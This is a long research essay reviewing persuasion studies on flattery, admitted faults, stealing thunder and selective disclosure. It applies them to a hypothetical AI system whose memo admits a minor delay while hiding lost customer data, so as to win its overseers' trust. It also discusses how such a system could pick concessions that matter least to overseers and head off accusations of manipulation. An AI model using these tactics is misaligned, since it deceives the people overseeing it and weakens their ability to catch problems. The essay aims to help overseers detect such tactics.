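*Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), a doctoral thesis, reports related work. People who imagined the purchase were more negative about a late compliment than the situation warranted. Real shoppers distinguished even less between early and late compliments, and reacted mainly to whether they were complimented at all. In another field experiment, the compliment followed a negative evaluation, which should have made the speaker seem less like a flatterer, but customers responded only slightly better. The negative evaluation is the closest thing to a concession in any of these studies, and the result suggests that a little candour does not help much once people have decided what a speaker's motives are.

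The late compliment is also the one that Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers tended to accept. The two findings are compatible because a busy customer can be less suspicious than an observer while being more suspicious than a customer who received no compliment. But the sunglasses study challenges the idea that suspicion always takes effort. People may be so practised at distrusting flattery from sales staff that the distrust is part of their automatic first impression. In a 2003 survey that Chan cites, only 10 per cent of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 9 per cent for national politicians.

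Whether a busy overseer is too trusting or too suspicious could then depend on their initial view of the AI system. An overseer who sees it as a helpful tool would tend to miss its tactics, while one who sees it as a salesperson would tend to raise false alarms.

Some of the shoppers' distrust may also have been justified, since a salesperson might flatter a customer after the sale to discourage a return or to bring the customer back. Main, Guo and White later made the same comparison using imagined purchases and asked how far the salesperson had been trying to influence the purchase. The average answer was 5.59 out of seven when the compliment came before the sale and 4.13 when it came after, which is still well above the bottom of the scale. In a larger online experiment, participants were almost as likely to think that the salesperson's main goal was a sale when the compliment came after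 the purchase (5.22) as when it came before (5.56).

### Telling the two apart

Main and colleagues chiefly wanted to know who could tell a persuader with a motive from one without. In a field experiment, 84 people at a business school stopped at a table of chocolate samples. The man at the table told some of them that he was a consultant for the chocolate company and others that he was a student research assistant. People who had worked in sales stayed longer when he said he was a student (3.69 minutes on average) than when he said he was a consultant (2.83). People without sales experience stayed about as long in both cases (3.10 and 3.13).

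This discernment depended on which role people had in mind. In a second experiment, with 161 students, former sales staff who first listed what they did at work were more willing to deal again with a salesperson who had flattered them late than with one who had flattered them early. Former sales staff who first listed what they did as shoppers showed no such difference.

The researchers think that sales experience helps people see the situation from the salesperson's side. When they encouraged 756 online participants to take that perspective, the timing of a compliment began to affect how willing people without sales experience were to deal with the salesperson again, though not how willing they were to buy. The evidence is tentative, because the test of whether the encouragement affected experienced and inexperienced people differently was not statistically significant. The task was also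 easy in one respect, because the experimenters gave participants a clear clue to the motive, whereas the memo gives its overseers none.

### In the conversation or reading it afterwards

None of these experiments involved an AI system, so applying them to overseers is an inference. Suppose one overseer questions the AI system live about the migration, and a colleague reads the transcript the next day. The first overseer is like the busy customer, following the answers while checking the schedule and thinking of the next question. The system's motive is probably also hard to see, because its usual job is to help.

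Kirmani and Campbell found that people often recognize persuasion late when it happens outside a sales setting. They asked 36 students to keep a diary of attempts to persuade them, and collected further accounts from another group. Several people described friends or relatives in terms like "I just thought he was being nice, but then I realized". One remembered an older sister who offered a cigarette and a beer at a party while their parents were away, then pointed out that neither of them could now tell their parents. The overseer in the conversation has little attention to spare and sees no obvious motive, so they should be more likely than the colleague to take a strategic concession at face value.

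The colleague's advantage depends on having time and considering the system's possible aims. Being outside a conversation can also distort judgement. Chan and Sengupta found that people who watch a salesperson flatter another customer react badly, even when the flattery is sincere, because it makes them envious (HKUST, 2016). An overseer is unlikely to envy a colleague for hearing about a three-week delay, but it would be wrong to assume that the reader of a transcript is a neutral judge.

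The overseer in the conversation can ask the AI system what other problems it has found, which the reader can't do. Gurney and colleagues' experiments also suggest that missing information is easier to notice in a conversation. The reader may therefore be better able to become suspicious, and the overseer in the conversation better able to find out whether the suspicion is justified. Kirmani and Campbell describe shoppers who bring a companion partly so that someone else is paying attention too. By the same reasoning, a second overseer who followed the conversation live would have an observer's spare attention and could still prompt the first to ask about lost data.

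## Do people recognise a concession as a tactic without being told?

As far as anyone has measured, most people don't recognise a concession as a tactic unless they are told. Shoppers often distrust a salesperson's compliment, but they don't seem to distrust an admitted fault in the same way. In the experiments closest to this question, admitting a fault made people less suspicious of the seller, even when the fault hardly mattered.

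The most direct evidence comes from three experiments on salespeople who admit a fault in what they are selling, reported in *The effect of the discounted attribute importance in two-sided messages* (Pizzutti, Basso and Gonçalves, 2016).

### Jeans, laptops and truffles

In the first experiment, 472 people read a story about trying on jeans in a shop. In every version, a salesperson said the jeans fit well. In some, the salesperson also said they were comfortable or did not need ironing. In others, the salesperson admitted that they were uncomfortable or did need ironing. Shoppers in an earlier test had cared a great deal about comfort and much less about ironing, so the experiment compared a serious admission with a minor one.

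Participants then wrote down what they had thought while reading. Two coders sorted these thoughts, one per person, by whether they showed suspicion of an ulterior motive (the salesperson was trying to make me buy) or not (the salesperson was honest or trying to help). Of the 472 thoughts, 264 were suspicious. The regression results imply that about nine in ten people wrote a suspicious thought after reading only praise, compared with about two in ten after reading an admission. Participants also trusted the salesperson more after an admission (5.40 out of seven) than after only praise (4.52).

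Pizzutti and colleagues conclude that the admission raised trust by keeping people from thinking about the salesperson's motives. Their statistics fit that account, but their measures of suspicion and trust overlap. "The salesperson was honest" counted as an unsuspicious thought, and the trust measure included a question about whether the salesperson was honest.

The second experiment is closer to the memo about the database migration, because the admission came with several points in favour. A salesperson told 221 students about five features of a laptop. Either all five were good, or four were good and the fifth was a weak battery, a single USB port or poor packaging. Admitting a weakness again raised trust, from 4.25 to between 5.02 and 5.21, and the admission worked equally well first or last. But the share of suspicious thoughts fell by only about 18 percentage points, compared with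 70 for the jeans, and this fall accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in trust. Perhaps four good points in a row sound like a sales pitch even with an admission, although the participants and the product had changed too. Overseers reading six reasons and one admission might likewise trust the AI system more while still suspecting its motives.

The students did not think the salesperson who admitted a fault knew more about laptops. An admission therefore seems to reassure people that the speaker is not holding back unwelcome facts, but it does not seem to make them think the speaker is better informed.

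In the third experiment, the researchers sold chocolate truffles for a dollar each at a stall on a university campus. The salesperson told 128 students that the truffles were tasty, then either praised or criticised their sweetness or their packaging.

| Second remark | Bought after praise | Bought after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| How sickly sweet the truffles were (important) | 66.7% | 34.4% |
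| How strong the packaging was (unimportant) | 56.7% | 60.6% |

Sales fell by about half when the salesperson admitted that the truffles were rather sickly, but did not fall when the salesperson admitted that the packaging was flimsy. Both admissions raised trust slightly, from 6.12 to 6.43 on average. The researchers did not ask these customers about ulterior motives. The salesperson was an experimenter who knew the purpose of each remark, which could have affected how it came across.

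A persuader who wants trust without losing the sale therefore has to know what the audience cares about. Admitting that the laptop had a single USB port reduced willingness to buy about as much as admitting that its battery was weak, although students had rated the port less important. Only admitting the poor packaging did no harm. No admission in the three experiments reliably increased sales above those from praise alone. The benefit may come later, because students who trusted the laptop salesperson more were also more willing to return to the shop and recommend it. An AI system that reports to the same overseers for years could gain in the same way, even if its admission did not help the migration.

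Pizzutti and colleagues advise retailers to survey their customers to find out which features matter least, then criticise one of those. They add that staff should not lie. A concession chosen this way is strategic. An AI system that had read its overseers' past comments could probably work out what matters least to them without a survey.

### What the coded thoughts leave out

An alert overseer might think that the AI system had admitted the delay in order to seem honest. The coders had no separate category for this kind of thought and would have counted it as suspicion of an ulterior motive, along with the much more ordinary thought that a salesperson wants a sale. So at most about two in ten people who read an admission about the jeans wrote that it was a tactic, and possibly none did. Some may have noticed the tactic without writing it down, or written several thoughts, only one of which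 was kept for the analysis.

Participants also rated how much they had expected the salesperson's behaviour, from one (unexpected) to seven (expected). For the jeans, the average was 5.29 after praise and 4.07 after an admission. People found the admission more surprising than praise, but not very surprising, and they still gave the salesperson considerable credit for it.

People can notice an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded, so higher trust does not prove that nobody spotted the tactic. *Voice Persuades* (2019) describes experiments in which speakers tried to persuade others through their tone of voice, for example by speaking louder and varying their volume. The attempts worked even when listeners detected them, because the speakers sounded more confident and no less sincere. Similarly, an overseer might notice that the sentence about the delay was there to win trust and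 still feel that a system willing to mention delays is probably fairly honest.

Researchers could find out more directly by asking people whether they see a concession as information or as an attempt to influence them. In *A Cognitive Toolbox for Persuasion*, Garcia-Marques and Loureiro (2024) asked such questions about seven other features of persuasive messages. Participants considered good arguments, expertise and a large number of arguments useful guides to whether a claim was true. They considered the speaker's looks and likeability and the claim's popularity much less useful, and chose these more often to convince other people than to convince themselves. If people view concessions as they view expertise, they will see little reason to guard against them.

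### Do people see through trivial admissions?

An audience alert to strategic concessions would give a persuader less credit for an admission that barely weakened their case. Attribution theory predicts the same. If only a very honest salesperson would call a pair of jeans uncomfortable, that admission should earn more trust than one about ironing them. Crowley and Hoyer had proposed that trust would rise with the importance of the admitted fault, and Pizzutti and colleagues expected to confirm this.

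They found no such difference. The salesperson scored 5.31 for trust after admitting that the jeans were uncomfortable and 5.48 after admitting that they needed ironing. A follow-up with 161 people used an even less important feature, the jeans' thermal properties, and got similar results.

Pizzutti and colleagues summarise two older studies of whether admitting a fault makes an advertisement more trustworthy. In 1987, Stayman, Hoyer and Leon found that readers trusted an advertisement admitting an unimportant fault no more than one with only praise. In 1993, Okechuku, Frost and Porchuk reported that admitting unimportant or moderately important faults made no reliable difference to trust, while admitting highly important ones reduced it. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, however, found no sign that the importance of the fault mattered.

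The setting could explain part of the conflict. Stayman and Okechuku studied advertisements, in which the company has planned every word, whereas a salesperson's remark in a changing room may seem spontaneous. A written memo is more like the advertisement, so overseers might be more likely to recognise a concession in one as a tactic. But Eisend's meta-analysis also covered advertising. Pizzutti and colleagues list several advertising studies in which a minor admission was enough to raise trust, including Settle and Golden's *Attribution Theory and Advertiser Credibility* (1974). Settle and Golden tested advertisements for five products and found that people had more confidence in the claims when the advertiser disclaimed superiority on some features.

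"Unimportant" may also have meant different things in different studies. The minor faults in the 2016 experiments averaged between about three and four on a seven-point scale of importance, so shoppers cared about them a little. An advertiser who admits a fault that nobody cares about might look ridiculous. If the 1987 advertisement came closer to doing that, its readers had more reason not to give the advertiser credit for the admission.

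A connection between the fault and the product's merits could also explain why studies disagree about whether admissions increase sales. *When Small Means Comfortable* (2003) uses the example of a place with little space, which readers may take to be cosy. A connection like this led people to think better of the advertised merits, especially when they had time to think. It is less likely to explain why studies disagree about trust, since the admissions in that study also raised the advertiser's credibility.

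None of this explains why an important admission reduced trust in 1993. Perhaps a serious fault makes people doubt the praise that comes with it, or wonder what else is wrong. Still, the 2016 experiments found the same pattern with three products, and the meta-analysis drew on many studies, so they deserve more weight than either of the older results. They suggest that people mostly reward the act of admitting a fault and give little thought to how damaging the admission is to the speaker. If overseers do the same, the AI system would gain about as much trust by admitting the three-week delay as by admitting that records had lost data, and the delay is far less likely to get the project cancelled.

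### Admitting the motive itself

A persuader can also admit an ulterior motive. Hotels ask guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, but many guests suspect the hotel mainly wants to save on laundry. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Mollifying green skepticism*, showed 243 people a hotel chain's Facebook post about such a programme. In half of the posts, the hotel acknowledged that it would save money.

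People who saw the acknowledgement were less sceptical of the hotel's environmental claims (3.0 against 4.1 out of seven) and more willing to take part (5.32 against 4.04). The size of the effect on scepticism is doubtful, because both averages are lower than the 4.73 reported for all participants together. If the direction is right, people gave the hotel credit for admitting something that many of them would have suspected anyway. An AI system might make a similar admission by writing that it was built to finish projects and so may favour finishing this one. That would be useful for the overseers to know, but it would not tell them about the lost data.

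People become suspicious of some caveats. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) studied the disclaimers at the end of advertisements, which announcers often read at high speed. According to Wake Forest University's *Speak Slowly or Carry a Trusted Brand, says Professor Kenny Herbst*, listeners took a fast disclaimer as a sign that the company was trying to trick them, and were less willing to buy. Unless they already trusted the brand, they reacted this way whether the disclaimer contained good news or bad, so they were responding to the announcer's delivery and not to what the company disclosed. A persuader can easily avoid this suspicion by slowing down, and an AI system's written admission has no tone of voice to arouse it.

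### Are sceptics better protected?

*When transparency pays off* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano, 2022) tested whether people who generally distrust advertising respond differently when an advertisement admits a fault. In three experiments, Brazilian students saw an advertisement whose headline either made one boast or admitted a fault before making the same boast. For example, a cable television company claimed the best price in the market, with or without first admitting that other companies had more high-definition channels. The students rated the advertisement's credibility and their interest in buying, then answered nine questions that measured their scepticism towards advertising in general.

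The admission raised trust and interest in buying only among the more sceptical students. For each product, the researchers calculated how sceptical a student had to be before the admission made a reliable difference, and what share of the sample was at least that sceptical.

| Product (participants) | Admitted fault | Sceptical enough for trust to rise | Sceptical enough for interest in buying to rise |
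|---|---|---|---|
| Cable television (140) | Fewer high-definition channels | 65% | 39% |
| Winter jacket (116) | Not light | 41% | 26% |
| Air conditioner (102) | No inverter, which keeps the compressor running steadily | 53% | 64% |

These shares depend partly on sample size, so they do not mark a natural boundary between two kinds of people. A larger experiment could have detected an effect among less sceptical students too. The overall pattern is more informative. When the headline contained only a boast, more sceptical students were less interested in buying each of the three products, and they found the advertisements for cable television and the air conditioner less credible. When the headline also contained an admission, scepticism made no reliable difference to either measure.

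Scepticism therefore gave students some protection against a boast, but the researchers detected no protection when the boast came with an admission. A sceptical overseer might heavily discount the AI system's six reasons, then read the sentence about the delay and trust the memo as much as a less sceptical colleague would. The company would then have gained nothing by choosing a sceptic.

This may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether admissions increase sales. If the effect appears only in sceptics, whether a study finds it will depend on how many sceptics are in the sample. Pizzutti and colleagues did not measure scepticism, so their average could have hidden a gain among the more sceptical shoppers.

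These results call for caution because all the participants were students, and they answered the questions about scepticism after seeing the advertisement, which could have influenced their answers. The researchers also deliberately chose faults of middling importance. For cable television, they asked 28 people to rate the features that matter in such a service and picked one that ranked fairly low. A strategic persuader would choose in much the same way, so the results probably apply more to strategic concessions than to those an honest adviser would make.

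### When thinking about tactics raises trust

Perhaps the sceptics did see the admission as a tactic and decided that it was a good sign. Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* makes this plausible. They first asked more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017). Consumers trusted some tactics, such as a promise to match competitors' prices or to refund customers who didn't like the product. They distrusted others, such as comparing the product to a precious jewel or stressing that an offer was for a limited time.

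In one of the later experiments, people looked at an advertisement for headphones. The researchers asked one group to consider why a company might have advertised that way, and the other to think about what they wanted from a pair of headphones. The first group liked the advertisement better than the second when it quoted good reviews from industry experts, but not when it used paid actors to praise the product.

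Thinking about persuasion can therefore increase trust if people consider the tactic respectable. Advice to "think about why the AI system wrote this" could backfire in the same way. An overseer who believes that honest systems admit faults would think about the sentence on the delay, take it as a sign of honesty, and trust the memo more.

Isaac and Grayson later found that reminders about bad motives can themselves make people sceptical. If a company trained its overseers only on examples of manipulative memos, they might become suspicious of every memo without getting better at judging any of them. The finding also limits which experiments can show whether people recognise a concession as a tactic without being told, because reminding participants that advertisers manipulate people partly tells them. Pizzutti and colleagues gave no such reminder, and most of their participants who read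 an admission about the jeans wrote nothing suspicious.

### Discernment or a rule of thumb?

Hernandez and colleagues argue that sceptical consumers are better at telling more credible advertising tactics from less credible ones. The sceptical students did distinguish between the two headlines, and the less sceptical students did not. But this shows discernment only if the headline with an admission was also the more honest one. The researchers varied whether an advertisement contained an admission, not whether the advertiser was hiding something worse. A student who simply trusted anyone who admitted a fault would have given the same answers as one with real insight into advertisers.

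That rule works only while honest persuaders admit faults more often than dishonest ones do. It may have worked for the students, since most advertisements they had seen probably contained only praise. But Hernandez and colleagues recommend two-sided advertisements, particularly for companies with distrustful customers, and Pizzutti and colleagues recommend admitting whatever customers care about least. As more companies take this advice, an admission becomes weaker evidence that a company is honest.

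Isaac and Grayson's consumers had better grounds for trusting their favourite tactics than the overseers had for trusting the AI system's admission of a delay. Grayson suggests that people trust price matching partly because they can verify it. A shop that promises to match a competitor's price and then refuses will quickly get caught. Overseers can verify the delay by looking at the schedule, but they were relying on the admission as a sign that nothing important was missing, and the schedule can't confirm that.

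Experience may not correct the mistake either. Hernandez and colleagues cite research by Darke and others, which found that consumers lose more trust when an advertising claim turns out to be false than they gain when one turns out to be true. People could learn to suspect exaggerated praise by buying the product and being disappointed. But a strategic concession will usually turn out to be true. The migration finishes three weeks late, as the AI system said it would, and the overseers have one more reason to believe the system next time. If they discover the lost data months later, they may not connect it with the system's concession about the schedule.

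To test discernment, an experimenter would have to vary the persuader's honesty separately from the admission. Some participants would read a memo from a system that had disclosed everything important, and others would read one from a system that had left out the lost data. Each memo would have two versions, one with the sentence about the delay and one without it. Participants would also need evidence beyond the memo, such as the system's past reports or a chance to ask it questions.

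A 2020 study by Plotkina and others varied honesty, though in online reviews rather than concessions. According to Hernandez and colleagues, it found that people did not know how to detect fake reviews. Warning them about deception made them more suspicious of fake and genuine reviews alike.

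## What happens when an audience is told that a concession was a tactic?

When an opponent tells mock jurors that an admission was a tactic, the admission stops helping the person who made it. This finding comes mainly from one experiment on a kind of concession that trial lawyers call stealing thunder, which means revealing damaging information about oneself or one's client before the other side does.

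The migration memo fits this description with a small change. Suppose an auditor has found the lost customer data and will report it on Friday, and the AI system admits the loss on Thursday. The overseers would have learned of the loss anyway, but the AI system admits it first because they may then mind it less.

### Two mock trials

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the same tactic on students acting as jurors. In the first study, 257 students read or heard an assault trial. The damaging fact was that the defendant had earlier convictions for the same crime. One version left the convictions out, in another the prosecutor brought them up, and in the third the defence lawyer mentioned them before the prosecutor did.

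In *Playing with Fire*, a law review article on this research, Stanchi reports that jurors were most inclined to believe the defendant was guilty when the prosecutor revealed the convictions, less inclined when the defence did, and least inclined when nobody mentioned them. The admission therefore helped only if the prosecutor would otherwise have revealed the convictions. Similarly, the AI system would do better not to mention the lost data if the auditor were never going to find it, so an admission like this may show mainly that the persuader expected to be found out.

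In the second study, 148 students heard a civil case about a shipyard worker who had been exposed to asbestos and died of lung cancer. An expert for the worker's side used medical records to attribute the cancer to asbestos, but had testified in an earlier trial that this method was not scientifically valid. The expert gave the same rather weak excuse no matter who raised the earlier testimony, saying that an expert could testify for either side of such a controversial issue.

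| Who revealed the earlier testimony | Jurors who found for the worker's side |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
| The opposing lawyer | 43% |
| The expert | 65% |

Only the difference between the last two rows is clearly larger than chance could produce. The expert's admission seems to have changed the verdict even though it barely changed jurors' views on whether asbestos had caused the worker's cancer.

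The civil trial is the fairer test. In the version of the assault trial where the defence lawyer added that the convictions had no bearing on guilt, the judge's instructions repeated the point. Stanchi notes that some of the benefit may therefore have come from the judge.

### When the prosecutor names the tactic

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, gave mock jurors the transcript of a vehicular homicide trial. The defendant had survived a head-on collision with minor injuries, but the other driver had died. The damaging fact was that the defendant had been drinking at a party beforehand. The blood alcohol test was unusable because the machine had broken.

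Their first experiment tested whether an admission has to come with an excuse. In one version, the defendant admitted to a couple of drinks but claimed to have felt safe to drive. In another, the defendant admitted the drinking without an excuse. According to Stanchi, only the admission without an excuse reliably reduced findings of guilt compared with having the prosecutor reveal the drinking. The excuse may have sounded self-serving.

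The second experiment used the bare admission and varied what the prosecutor did next. The prosecutor went over the drinking again, made no use of it, or accused the defendant during cross-examination of trying to manipulate the jury by being the first to reveal damaging information. For comparison, other jurors read a version in which the drinking first came out under the prosecutor's questioning, or one in which nobody mentioned it.

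The admission helped the defendant whether or not the prosecutor mentioned the drinking again. This counts against the idea that jurors discount a fact because they have already heard it when the prosecutor raises it. But jurors who heard the accusation of manipulation did not differ reliably in their findings of guilt from jurors who first heard about the drinking from the prosecutor. Dolnik and colleagues concluded that the tactic stopped working once the other side exposed it.

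The lack of a reliable difference doesn't rule out a remaining benefit too small to detect. The accusation also combined information about a tactic with the claim that the defendant was a manipulator. That claim could have hurt the defendant even if jurors had learned nothing about how admissions work. An experiment could separate the two effects by having a judge explain the tactic without accusing anyone.

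The accusation worked even though it came from the prosecutor, who wanted a conviction and had an obvious reason to discredit the defendant. An overseer might be just as ready to believe a rival software company that says the AI system's admission was a ploy.

The closest later parallel comes from crisis communication, where a company announces its own bad news before journalists can. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that this helped only when participants were not explicitly aware of a persuasive intent in the company's message. General cynicism about corporations seems to reduce the benefit less. Kim and Lee (2022), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder*, found that some consumers distrusted the strategy because they distrusted all corporations, but in their experiment a company that disclosed its own crisis still came across as more ethical than one whose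 crisis others had revealed.

### A more honest speaker or a milder fact?

In Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005), Kipling Williams, who worked on both sets of mock trials, gave two reasons why stealing thunder works. It makes the lawyer and client look honest, and it makes jurors think the news "must not be so bad if the attorney is willing to bring it up".

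If admitting the data loss makes the AI system look honest, the overseers will give more weight to its six reasons for continuing. If the admission instead makes the loss look minor, they will give those reasons no extra weight, but they will underrate the loss.

Researchers call the second explanation "change of meaning". Friestad and Wright use the same phrase for an almost opposite process, in which someone comes to see a feature of a message as a tactic. Jurors who hear a defendant admit to drinking may see the drinking as less serious. When the prosecutor then calls the admission a trick, the jurors see the admission itself differently, and the drinking may look serious again.

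The evidence on the two explanations conflicts. In the 1993 trials, a path analysis (a check of whether data fit a proposed chain of causes) suggested that admissions affected verdicts by making the speaker more credible. Dolnik and colleagues tested the same chain differently. *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) describes their method in three steps.

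1. Stealing thunder has to change how far the message persuades.
2. It has to change how credible the speaker seems.
3. Once the analysis holds credibility constant, the effect on persuasion has to shrink.

Credibility failed the third step. The first collision experiment also suggests that credibility did not explain the verdicts, because the bare admission reduced findings of guilt without making the defendant more credible, while the admission with an excuse made the defendant more credible but did not reliably reduce findings of guilt. Jurors did rate the damaging evidence as weaker when the defendant had revealed it first. But Dolnik and colleagues warned that they could not tell when this change took place, so jurors may have acquitted first and then played down the evidence to justify the verdict.

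Kotowski had two objections to the test. One is that the credibility score may have mixed trustworthiness with expertise, which could affect persuasion differently, and that nobody had shown the score to be reliable. This objection is fair and also applies to the 1993 trials. The other is that credibility may not be the only cause. That is a weaker objection to the test as Kotowski describes it, since the effect should still shrink if credibility is only part of the cause.

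Studies of companies give more support to the credibility explanation. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that a company's own disclosure could soften the impact of bad news because people saw the company as more trustworthy, though disclosure made no difference for companies that already had a good reputation. In Lee's experiment, disclosing a crisis first did not change how severe people thought it was. Both explanations may be right in different settings, but the case that disclosure makes a fact seem milder relies heavily on ratings that jurors may have given after making up their minds.

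The prosecutor's accusation doesn't show which explanation is right, because it should work under either one. If the defendant admitted the drinking to manipulate the jury, the admission isn't a sign of honesty or a sign that the drinking was trivial.

### Jurors who are paying attention

Some jurors may discount an admission without a prosecutor's help. In *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006) had people listen to a criminal trial in which the damaging fact was the defendant's record. The researchers made careful listening difficult for one group by using a quieter, faster recording with more complex language and by having these jurors also note their impressions of the sound quality. They told this group that it was only helping to test the materials, and told the other group that its answers mattered.

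Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only among the distracted jurors, who seem to have used the speaker's apparent credibility as a shortcut. Stanchi adds that the attentive jurors were, if anything, more likely to convict when the defence revealed the record first. The researchers suggested that these jurors suspected a trick and either overcorrected or resented the attempt to manipulate them.

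This fits the earlier finding that busy customers are slower to suspect flattery, and it would be good news for overseers with time to read. But the researchers were guessing at what the attentive jurors thought. Those jurors might have weighed the evidence more closely without ever thinking of the admission as a tactic. Kotowski also cites an unpublished 1995 study by Ondrus and Williams, which found instead that stealing thunder worked better on people who were not mentally busy.

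### Knowing that the fact would have come out anyway

Kotowski's own experiment, done for a master's thesis, was about a different kind of awareness. Each of 180 students read three stories. In one, a bicycle maker facing a lawsuit had started using weaker pedals. In another, an applicant for a bank teller job had lost a similar job for stealing money. In the third, a friend's new partner had a curable sexually transmitted infection.

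Some students also read that the damaging fact could come out even if these characters didn't admit it. The injured cyclists' lawyers had test results on the pedals, the bank ran background checks, and a mutual friend knew about the infection. Kotowski expected these students to see the admission as self-serving and find it less persuasive. The table shows how persuasive students found each character, on a scale from 1 to 100, when the admission came without a rebuttal.

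| Who revealed the fact | Bicycle maker | Job applicant | New partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.8 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Someone else | 46.4 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| The character, with no mention of another way it could come out | 42.2 | 43.0 | 62.1 |
| The character, after students read that it could come out anyway | 43.9 | 41.9 | 62.1 |

The last two rows differ only slightly, and the differences are well within chance. But the admission had hardly any benefit, so the extra information had little to remove. No story's character was reliably more persuasive after confessing than when someone else revealed the secret. The job applicant did reliably worse by confessing than by saying nothing.

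The information may also have made little impression. When Kotowski checked whether students had taken it in, the information explained only 4 per cent of the variation in their answers for the bicycle maker, 5 per cent for the job applicant and 17 per cent for the new partner. The booklet was 25 pages long, which some students complained about, and 33 students left many questions blank. The study therefore doesn't show that people ignore whether a fact was going to come out anyway.

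Even a stronger version of the experiment would not have repeated the one with the prosecutor. Kotowski's students learned that staying silent might not have worked for the character, whereas the jurors heard an explanation of why the defendant had spoken. A student could know that the bank would check the applicant's past and still think it decent of the applicant to mention the theft first.

Overseers reading the original memo are in much the same position as Kotowski's students. They know that the delay was no secret, but nobody has told them why the AI system mentioned it. There is some evidence that people consider how secret a fact was when they judge someone for admitting it. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, cite a 2018 study by Krylova and others in which people who confessed seemed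 more credible when nobody else was likely to have found out.

### How much benefit is there to remove?

Other studies, like Kotowski's, found little effect. Kathrine Williams (2011), in *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal Social Attraction*, tested the tactic face to face with 120 people. The results mostly contradicted the predictions, perhaps because of poor execution and unreliable measures. Struthers and McMinn (2012), in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation*, had 120 students read about a man with a conviction for assault. Whether he or the narrator revealed it mattered only in combination with whether he fitted a racial stereotype. They also describe two unpublished studies of dating in which admitting herpes or a past drinking problem made no reliable difference.

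Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues provide the best estimate of the effect on reputation. They pooled six of their own experiments, including unpublished ones, with 1,573 participants. People trusted a politician or doctor who confessed to wrongdoing more than one whose wrongdoing a third party revealed, but the effect was small (a correlation of 0.13 for trustworthiness and 0.09 for credibility). The researchers did not measure verdicts or other decisions.

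The experiments mainly tested whether a confession works better if it comes with a reason. In one, a politician's team had accepted money from a banned donor. On a scale from one to nine, the politician scored 3.76 for trustworthiness when a committee revealed this, and 4.75 when he confessed. He scored 5.63 when he also explained his confession, saying that dishonesty is unjust and that he did not want to break the public's trust.

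This means a persuader could explain an admission before a prosecutor calls it a tactic. Both the politician's explanation and the prosecutor's accusation give the audience a motive for the admission without proof. An AI system could write that it is reporting the lost data because its overseers have a right to know, and they might then be slower to believe anyone who called the report a ploy. Nobody in these studies heard both accounts, so it is unclear which one people would believe.

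A persuader who admits a weakness first may also make the opponent who speaks second less credible. Stanchi describes a study by Rice and Leggett in which a family sued a carmaker after a young man died when his car overturned. When the family's lawyer was the first to mention the young man's drinking, mock jurors thought better of that lawyer and rated the carmaker's lawyer as less honest and more nervous. By the same logic, the overseers might find the auditor's report on Friday slightly unfair to an AI system that had owned up the day before.

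### Removing the benefit without improving the judgment

After the prosecutor's accusation, jurors judged the defendant about as harshly as if the prosecutor had revealed the drinking. The facts were the same in both versions, and jurors arguably should not care who mentions them first. But the experiment measured only whether the tactic had lost its benefit, not whether the jurors' judgments had become more accurate. The case was fictional, so there was no true answer about how much the drinking should have counted.

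In some cases, exposing the tactic could make judgments worse. The judge in the 1993 assault trial said the earlier convictions were irrelevant to guilt. By that standard, the best verdicts came from jurors who never heard about the convictions, and stealing thunder moved the other jurors' verdicts closer to those. If the prosecutor had exposed the tactic, jurors might have gone back to giving the convictions undeserved weight. In the collision trial, however, the drinking did bear on guilt, so jurors who discounted it were more likely to be mistaken.

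The jurors also had an easier task than the overseers. They already knew about the drinking when the accusation came, and only had to decide how much it mattered. If someone tells the overseers that the original memo's sentence about the delay is a tactic, they may stop giving the memo credit for it, but they still won't know about the lost data.

Someone could make the same accusation against an honest defendant, who might admit to drinking because the court ought to know. The experiment did not include such a defendant, and jurors had no evidence about the defendant's reasons, so we can't tell whether they would have rejected a false accusation. They responded as people would if they believed any accusation of manipulation. An opponent could use this against an honest AI system by calling each of its admissions a trick, without checking any records. The auditor's report would help the overseers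 more, because they could learn from it what had happened to the data.

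## How much should a rational listener discount a concession?

Jurors stopped rewarding an admission when they heard the prosecutor call it a tactic, but they had no way to tell how much weight it still deserved. Economists have worked out the right discount for a simpler situation, in which an adviser can hide facts but can't invent them. It depends on how many advisers would hide something and how much they usually have to hide.

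Sometimes the listener doesn't need to discount anything. Suppose the overseers know that the AI system ran ten tests on the migrated records. If it shows them only nine results, they will assume the tenth was as bad as possible, so the system does better to show the tenth unless it really was that bad. Economists call this unravelling. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022), Grossman and Milgrom separately established the result in 1981, and Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when the listener isn't sure whether the adviser has any evidence. The overseers of the migration don't actually know how many tests the system ran, so they can infer little from its silence about the lost data.

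### An adviser who can hide arguments but not invent them

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) models an adviser of this kind. A listener has to choose between two options, and the adviser knows every relevant argument. Each argument favours one option, and all count equally. The listener can verify any argument the adviser shows, but can't verify that there are no more. An honest adviser shows every argument. A strategic adviser wants one particular option to win, whatever its merits, and may leave arguments out. The listener knows which option a strategic adviser would favour, but not whether this adviser is strategic.

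Almost every option has some drawback, so honest advisers nearly always have one to report. If every strategic adviser showed only favourable arguments, a report without drawbacks would nearly always come from a strategic adviser, and listeners would trust it less than a report with a drawback or two. Some strategic advisers would then do better by conceding something. Dziuda's example from advertising is dBase IV, a database program whose advertisement admitted that it cost more than competing products and handled errors less well.

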